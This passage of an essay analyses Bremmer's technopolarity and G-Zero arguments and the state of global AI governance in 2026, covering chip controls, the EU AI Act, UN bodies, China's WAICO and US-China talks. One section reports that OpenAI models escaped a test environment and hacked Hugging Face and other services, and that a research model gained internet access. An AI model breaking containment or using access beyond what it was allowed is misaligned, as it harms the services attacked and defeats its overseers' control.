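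Drezner, who had also disputed Bremmer's verdict on the 2008 crisis, went further in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, written in late 2022. He thought that a year of news had already refuted the idea:

- The Chinese government stopped the sale of TikTok to an American company. An insider said that it would rather see the company die.
- The United States restricted chip sales to China, at a cost to globalist companies such as Apple and Intel.
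- Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and then had to accept the European Union's rules for it.

Drezner answered the Marxist claim that the state depends on capital by arguing that capital also depends on the state, and that companies adapt when politics changes. Bremmer had made the second point when he wrote that national champions would prosper as the United States and China drew apart. Drezner allowed that some multinationals can exert power "for a generation or two". But Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had said much the same half a century earlier, and decades of research then showed that this power hadn't transformed world politics.

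Later events have weakened some of his evidence. He cited Meta's falling share price and Musk's troubles at Twitter as signs of weakness, but by January 2026, according to Bradford, the six largest American technology companies were worth $20 trillion, and Musk had helped elect a president. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*, which disputes Bremmer's forecast that companies will outgrow government control, notes that people often call corporations "colossal" compared with smaller countries. Bradford observes that Nvidia, which designs AI chips, was briefly worth over $5 trillion, while only three countries have a gross domestic product (GDP) above that. Such comparisons prove little, because GDP is what a country produces in one year, while a company's market value is what investors will pay for all its future profits.

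The chip controls are the critics' best evidence, because a government told some of the world's richest companies whom they could sell to, and they complied. According to *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025), the Biden administration limited exports of high-end chips to China and American involvement in Chinese AI development in October 2022. It extended the controls to more countries in 2023 and 2024, then adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers by their alignment with US security interests and set stricter licensing for the lower tiers. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies are very important to chipmaking, coordinated with the administration.

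The controls worked as commands because chips are physical goods that few companies can make. They also required political will. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell draws on interviews with former Biden officials to show that they were betting that holding China back was worth the lost exports and the damage to relations. Farrell thinks the consensus behind this bet is crumbling.

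### From rivals to partners

By 2025 Bremmer thought that none of his three futures had quite come about. "The Technopolar Paradox" describes a world with two poles. In the United States, technology companies increasingly shape national policy. In China, the government took full control of the sector after cracking down on Alibaba's Jack Ma in 2020, and even the largest companies now operate at Xi Jinping's discretion. Most other countries have to lean toward one or the other. The paradox is that a technology that early enthusiasts expected to empower individuals may be helping to concentrate power in companies or governments.

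Bremmer attributed the American half to a change in what some technology leaders wanted. Social networks had grown with little help from government, but AI, aerospace and quantum computing need state support to expand. So people like Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, who had once hoped to make the state obsolete, tried to capture it instead. In what Bremmer called a "leveraged buyout" of the government, Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024, then ran the Department of Government Efficiency while keeping control of his companies. The department gained access to federal data and purged tens of thousands of civil servants.

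On China, Bremmer came to agree with his critics. In 2021 he wrote that Chinese companies, like American ones, were taking over functions of the state, but in 2025 he wrote that the state had won. He also came close to Drezner's argument about dependence when he said that frontier technologies need state backing.

For the United States, Bremmer's answer is that if companies have captured the government, its orders don't show that the state is in charge, because the companies may have wanted them. But this gives up much of what made his idea new. In 2021 he had argued that Big Tech differed from the East India Company, Henry Ford and J. P. Morgan because those three had worked through governments, which remained "at least nominally" in charge even when business captured policy. A company that gets its way by capturing Washington is also working through a government.

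Bremmer warned that the alliance might not last, and by July 2025 Musk had left his post and was feuding with Trump. Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat. SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts at stake, and the government had no easy replacement for SpaceX, so the relationship looks more like mutual dependence than capture.

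### Able but often unwilling

Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, accepts that companies have real authority and argues that states are reasserting themselves because of it. He calls the leading AI companies "digital warlords" because they control inputs that everyone else needs. Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centers, and its programming interface has become the standard for AI development, so its private rules bind developers everywhere. International trade law can do little about this because it was designed to discipline states.

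Governments therefore act alone, through export controls and bans, or form what Weymouth calls techno-blocs, selective alliances of states and companies. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed to adopt American security standards and to supply money and cheap energy in return for Nvidia chips. Such deals give states more control over AI, but they also turn the companies they regulate into partners. Techno-blocs fit G-Zero fairly well, because they serve their members and exclude others. They fit a technopolar world less well, because the companies need governments to open markets and approve exports. The term "warlord" seems too strong for a company that needs a license to sell its best product.

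Bradford argues that governments can stop mergers, collect taxes and ban AI systems, while companies that dislike the rules can only obey or leave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted that the company might leave the EU because of its regulations, but withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now uses definitions from Californian and EU law to determine which models it covers. But Bradford also thinks governments often don't want to use their power. In Washington, companies have so far avoided binding regulation by arguing that it would weaken America against China.

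Bremmer's original test of will and ability applies here too. The critics show that states have the ability to command technology companies. Bremmer's examples show companies deciding things that states have left to them. That power is real, but companies hold it only until a government takes it back.

### Who decided in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and was still holding off on its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its paper "Managing frontier AI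 risk" (November 2026). Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that no incident had prompted the delay.

After a plane crash, a public authority decides whether other planes of that type may fly. Here the companies decided what to stop, when to stop it and when to restart it, which is strong evidence for Bremmer's view of who makes the decisions. It is weaker evidence that companies can lead, because a pause binds only the company that announces it. Competitors share in any gain in safety and can use the time to catch up, and no AI company is dominant enough to act as a hegemon.

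The US government mostly sought voluntary cooperation from companies. An executive order in June invited them to give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contained safety promises but no dates.

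On December 3, Trump's AI task force announced safety deadlines for six technology companies. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that officials and company leaders agreed on the deadlines under a "nonbinding accord".

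The White House got six competitors to accept the same obligations on the same schedule, which no company could have done alone. This reduces each company's fear of being the only one to hold back. But the companies helped set the terms, they will hire their own auditors, and they face no penalty under the accord if they miss a deadline. So the government can set an agenda, but the companies still decide how far to follow it. A missed deadline would be more informative than the signing was, because the White House would have to choose between letting it pass and using the powers it has, such as federal contracts.

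## Is anyone leading the governance of AI?

The White House accord covers six American companies, so even if all six keep their promises, developers in China and elsewhere remain outside it. Bremmer thinks almost nobody is governing AI at the global level, and his warnings have grown more urgent since 2024.

### Bremmer's case

Each January, Eurasia Group ranks the year's ten biggest political risks. AI was on the list in 2024, 2025 and 2026, each time for a different reason. "Ungoverned AI" came fourth in 2024. Eurasia Group (2025) recalled that it had expected politics, inertia, defection and the pace of the technology to leave global guardrails too weak. "AI unbound", eighth in 2025, warned that most governments were choosing lighter regulation while new models were becoming able to act on their own and replicate themselves. "AI eats its users", eighth again in Eurasia Group's *Top Risks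 2026* (2026), predicts that some companies, under pressure to earn revenue, will adopt extractive business models that threaten social and political stability.

The 2025 entry conceded that the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations had all completed notable initiatives in 2024, but argued that these would not keep pace without sustained support from governments and companies. That is a careful claim, since rules can exist and still be too weak, but Bremmer is often less careful. Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026) quotes him and Kupchan describing an AI boom with "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination". At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI (GZERO Media, 2026).

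In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (July 2026), Bremmer compares AI to nuclear weapons and financial crises, which also required countries to work together. Many startups already use Chinese models because they are cheap and increasingly competitive, so rules made only in Washington would miss much of the technology. Bremmer wants governments to monitor AI, warn one another of threats and prevent harmful uses. His proposal is more modest than the title suggests, because only preventing harmful uses clearly needs a referee, in the sense of someone who can impose penalties.

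More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, along with Bill Gates, had urged the US government to slow AI development. By the end of August, Bremmer was "increasingly convinced that they are right", as he writes in GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026). He doesn't expect a slowdown, because political leaders lack expertise, companies won't regulate themselves and China shows no sign of pausing. His point about companies was already a little too strong, because OpenAI had announced a pause in some of its training that month.

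UN Secretary-General António Guterres shares Bremmer's worry. In GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), he warns that an unchecked race between the United States and China will end in catastrophe. He attributes the danger to the two powers' actions, while Bremmer puts more weight on the lack of leadership. Elizabeth Cousens, who heads the United Nations Foundation, is more hopeful. She argues in GZERO Media's *Is the world moving toward a global agreement on AI governance?* (2026) that governments increasingly want international coordination.

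Whether AI governance has a leadership vacuum depends on whether any candidate qualifies as a leader. Kindleberger's test is whether a country is willing and able to lead. We can also consider whether other governments adopt its rules, because if none do, it governs only itself.

### The United States

The United States is the country most able to lead, with the strongest models and control over who buys the best chips. But Trump doesn't want to lead an effort to write global rules. At his talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

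The Trump administration does want to lead on supply chains. Pax Silica is an American initiative to strengthen the supply of chips, critical minerals and other inputs for AI. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), Bremmer calls it "good" and "overdue", but doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between American and Chinese technology. Many governments already fear depending too much on the United States, and Trump's policies "might not have staying power". Bremmer also questions whether countries should treat AI as zero-sum.

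Events that autumn gave those governments more reason to hesitate, since a country that builds its economy on American chips has to accept that the terms may change. On November 16 the administration issued a rule against overseas data centers that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Bremmer (2026) explains in *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* that the rule also adds license requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers more likely than most countries to let chips leak to China.

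Some countries do follow the United States in its contest with China, as the Netherlands and Japan did on chip export controls. This makes the United States the leader of a bloc, but it leaves open who would set limits that apply to both sides.

### China

Bremmer and Roubini ruled China out as a global leader in 2011 because it did not want the burdens of leadership, but China now says it wants to take them on for AI. It released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Just Security reads the plan as part of a strategy to present China as a champion of multilateralism, in direct opposition to American export controls. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes its substance less favorably, as a vision of centralized, state-led AI in which sovereignty means state control.

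On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China had proposed the organization a year earlier, and until the signing, which Guterres attended, no country had formally announced that it would join. Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania were among the countries that signed on July 31 (Fudan University, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese state news agency report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 & 孙, 2026).

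So China has followers, and it is paying at least some of the costs of organizing them. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the agreement's stated aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chinese foreign ministry says the organization will concentrate on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South. That could matter a great deal to Laos or Togo, but it would do little about a dangerous frontier model, because China is the only founding member with leading developers of its own and nothing in those aims commits China to restrain them.

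*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI. For a country that can't train its own model, these free models resemble the public goods that a hegemon provides. But every dangerous model that anyone can download makes a weakest-link problem worse, so releasing models freely can also undermine safety.

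### The European Union

Unlike either great power, the EU has passed a broad, binding law on AI. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a system on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

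Europe's influence depends mostly on the size of its market, which foreign companies rarely want to leave. Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". OpenAI's use of definitions from EU law in its safety framework is a small example.

The EU's will to regulate AI has weakened, however. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. It took effect on July 27, 2026, days before those duties would have begun. According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the new start dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The package also tightened the rules in one respect, by banning "nudification" apps.

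The postponement doesn't affect the basic duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk. But it weakens Europe's example, because other governments thinking of copying the high-risk rules can't yet see how they work. Europe also has few frontier developers of its own. It can fine a foreign company or keep a model off its market, but it can't stop the company from training the model.

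### The United Nations

Bremmer helped design part of the UN's approach to governing AI. POLITICO's *Bremmer*, a 2024 podcast episode, introduces him as a member of the UN's AI advisory body and a co-author of its report. The report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025.

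The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance cannot give orders. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. Under the resolution, they write an annual report that is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue brings governments and others together once a year to compare approaches, and its co-chairs write a summary. The panel is close to the scientific body that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, but it lacks the access to companies' models that Suleyman described on PBS. The UN has no equivalent of the stability board they proposed.

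The UN's main asset is its legitimacy, which comes from having nearly every country as a member. It can lead only by bringing countries together, and it can't substitute for the will of its strongest members.

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum on conventional arms in Geneva. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, they agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

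This decision doesn't fully support either side of the argument about G-Zero. Governments agreed to go ahead even though two of the leading military powers were reluctant, so a process can advance without a great power pushing it. But this one took 13 years to reach the drafting stage, and the reluctant powers can still weaken the result.

### A G-2 for AI?

In 2012 Bremmer thought joint leadership by the United States and China was possible but unlikely. The two governments took some steps toward it on AI in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue with the United States but gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that the US government had issued no similar statement. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*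 (2026) was more optimistic and credited the summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

The US and China held a dialogue on AI safety in September, when Xi visited the White House. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) describes the dialogue as formal and mentions an emergency channel for AI incidents. Officials had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, but no second round followed. The new channel will matter more if it continues after the leaders who set it up have left office.

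The Shenzhen talks in November went further in words. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. The newer promise is broader, but it is harder to hold either government to it because neither has put it in writing.

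After the September summit, Bremmer argued in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that the United States and China appeared to be heading toward confrontation on AI. On the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, he acknowledged that overall relations were warming, but thought it would be hard for Trump or the next president to sustain that while blocking China's efforts to catch up in AI. The chip rule, issued three days before the meeting, illustrates his point. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* is more pessimistic, comparing Trump's hope of running the world with Xi to the failed détente of Nixon and Brezhnev. On this view, strategic competition rules out real cooperation however well Trump and Xi get along.

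That view is probably too pessimistic about small agreements. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 while they were still racing to build missiles, because neither wanted a war by mistake. An AI incident channel could work for the same reason. It wouldn't amount to a G-2, though, because a G-2 would also set an agenda for other countries. So far the United States and China have mostly tried to manage the danger they pose to each other, while each recruits partners against the other. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), published only six weeks before Xi's visit, covers this recruitment.

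### Vacuum, G-2 or patchwork?

The best argument that a vacuum exists is a hypothetical case in which a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model. The UN panel could describe the risk in its next report, the incident channel could carry a warning, and the EU could threaten a fine, but no international body could stop the release. A long list of institutions is therefore poor evidence that anyone governs the most dangerous decisions. The company's own government, in Washington or Beijing, might well be able to stop the release, but no international rule obliges it to act.

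The best evidence for an emerging G-2 is how concentrated AI is. People in nearly 150 countries use it, but two countries control most of the infrastructure, according to a graphic listed in GZERO Media's *ai governance*. Their governments could therefore settle most of the important issues without waiting for 190 others. That is a good reason to want a deal between them, but "G-2" is a weak description of 2026, since their main joint product is a channel for talks.

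The third possibility is a patchwork of overlapping rule-makers with no single leader. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) calls the landscape "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding", which fits the record. European law binds American companies, 38 countries have joined a Chinese organization, and diplomats in Geneva are about to draft rules on weapons. Roberts and colleagues thought strengthening such a patchwork was more realistic than building a central authority. But a patchwork lets governments choose the forum with the weakest requirements, and some problems may fall outside every forum.

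"Patchwork" is an accurate description of most of what governments have done about AI. Bremmer's "next to no governance" is not, though he is largely right if he means only the governance of frontier development. The disagreement is partly about what to count, because many laws and organizations deal with AI but almost no one could halt a reckless developer.

### Does coordination need a leader?

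Bremmer's favorite comparison, with global finance, suggests that AI governance may not need a leader. In the 2023 video *The AI power paradox*, he pointed out that the Americans, Chinese and Europeans still "all work together" in the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the IMF despite their conflicts, because global finance is too important to let fail. Keohane argued more generally in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions give governments information about one another and make agreements easier to reach, so cooperation can survive the decline of the hegemon that started it. This argument helps less with AI, where many of the institutions are new.

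The answer also depends on the task. If two countries need a common format for reporting AI incidents, each gains by using whatever the other uses. Someone has to suggest a format, but nobody has to enforce it. Safety research that everyone can use is harder to fund because each country would like another to pay, so a rich and willing leader helps.

Restraint is harder still, but two moderately patient rivals can sustain it without a leader. Suppose each chooses every year whether to hold back or race. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single year both will race, since racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. But they meet again every year, and each can threaten to race forever once the other cheats. Let *d* be the value a government places on next year's payoff as a fraction of this year's. Holding back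 is then worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, and cheating is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is worth at least as much as cheating if *d* is at least 1/3.

Two changes make this much harder, and both are realistic for AI. If governments believe that a short lead could be decisive, the reward for cheating might be 10 instead of 4, and *d* must then be at least 7/9. If a rival can cheat for two years before anyone notices, *d* must be at least 0.58 even with the original payoffs. A hegemon could help by punishing cheats. Inspections that catch cheats early would also help, and two rivals can arrange those between themselves. The United States and China have announced a channel for reporting incidents, but no way to check each other's reports.
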